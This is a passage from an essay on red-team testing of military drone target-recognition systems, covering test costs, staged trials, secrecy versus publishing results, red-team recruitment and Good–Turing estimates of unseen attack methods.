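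Directive 3000.09's clause on countermeasures that substantially differ is already a weak form of expiry, but it sets no date and doesn't cover semi-autonomous weapons. The annual review in NSPM-11 applies to the directive's text, not to any weapon's test results.

### Cost, secrecy and imagination

At an assumed $2,000 per pass, including crews and range time, 1,800 drone passes would cost $3.6 million, close to the value of Kitware's two-year contract. Testers can reduce that cost by starting with ten passes per family. If the system fails against a family 40% of the time, ten passes have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one failure, and testers can then skip the other 290. If the system passes this first stage against only two of the six families, the total falls to 640 passes, or about $1.3 million.

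Running a test like that every month would cost about $15 million a year, the price of some 2,600 Hornets. A large army could afford this for one widely used recogniser, but not for every type of drone it flies. Ukraine uses around 400 types, according to CSIS. Sharing one recogniser among many types would spread the cost, but it would also make each captured drone more useful to the enemy.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing the results than to running the test. If a report names the worst family, the enemy can learn from it what to build. But if everything is secret, legislators and allies can't tell a demanding test from an easy one. An army could publish the number of families and trials, the red team's budget and access, and the date, while keeping the failures classified. Readers could then see from the date when a validation was old. Keeping the worst family secret only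 delays the enemy, who can find it by watching which vehicles survive.

The hardest objection to answer is that a red team may not anticipate what the enemy will try. Contractors who have spent years on neural networks may try computed patterns and overlook a disguise as simple as a fir tree. Armies can reduce this problem by recruiting truck drivers, decoy builders and soldiers back from the front for the red team, and testing with captured decoys and enemy camouflage. SABER's plan includes military operators as well as companies and government laboratories.

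If several red teams work separately, testers can estimate how much they have missed. In Good–Turing estimation, the chance that the next success will use a new method is roughly the share of successes so far whose method appeared only once. If the teams get past the system 40 times, and ten of those successes each used a method that nobody repeated, the next success has about a one-in-four chance of using a method the testers haven't seen. This assumes that the enemy thinks much as the red teams do. An enemy with more people, more time and lives at stake would probably find more methods.
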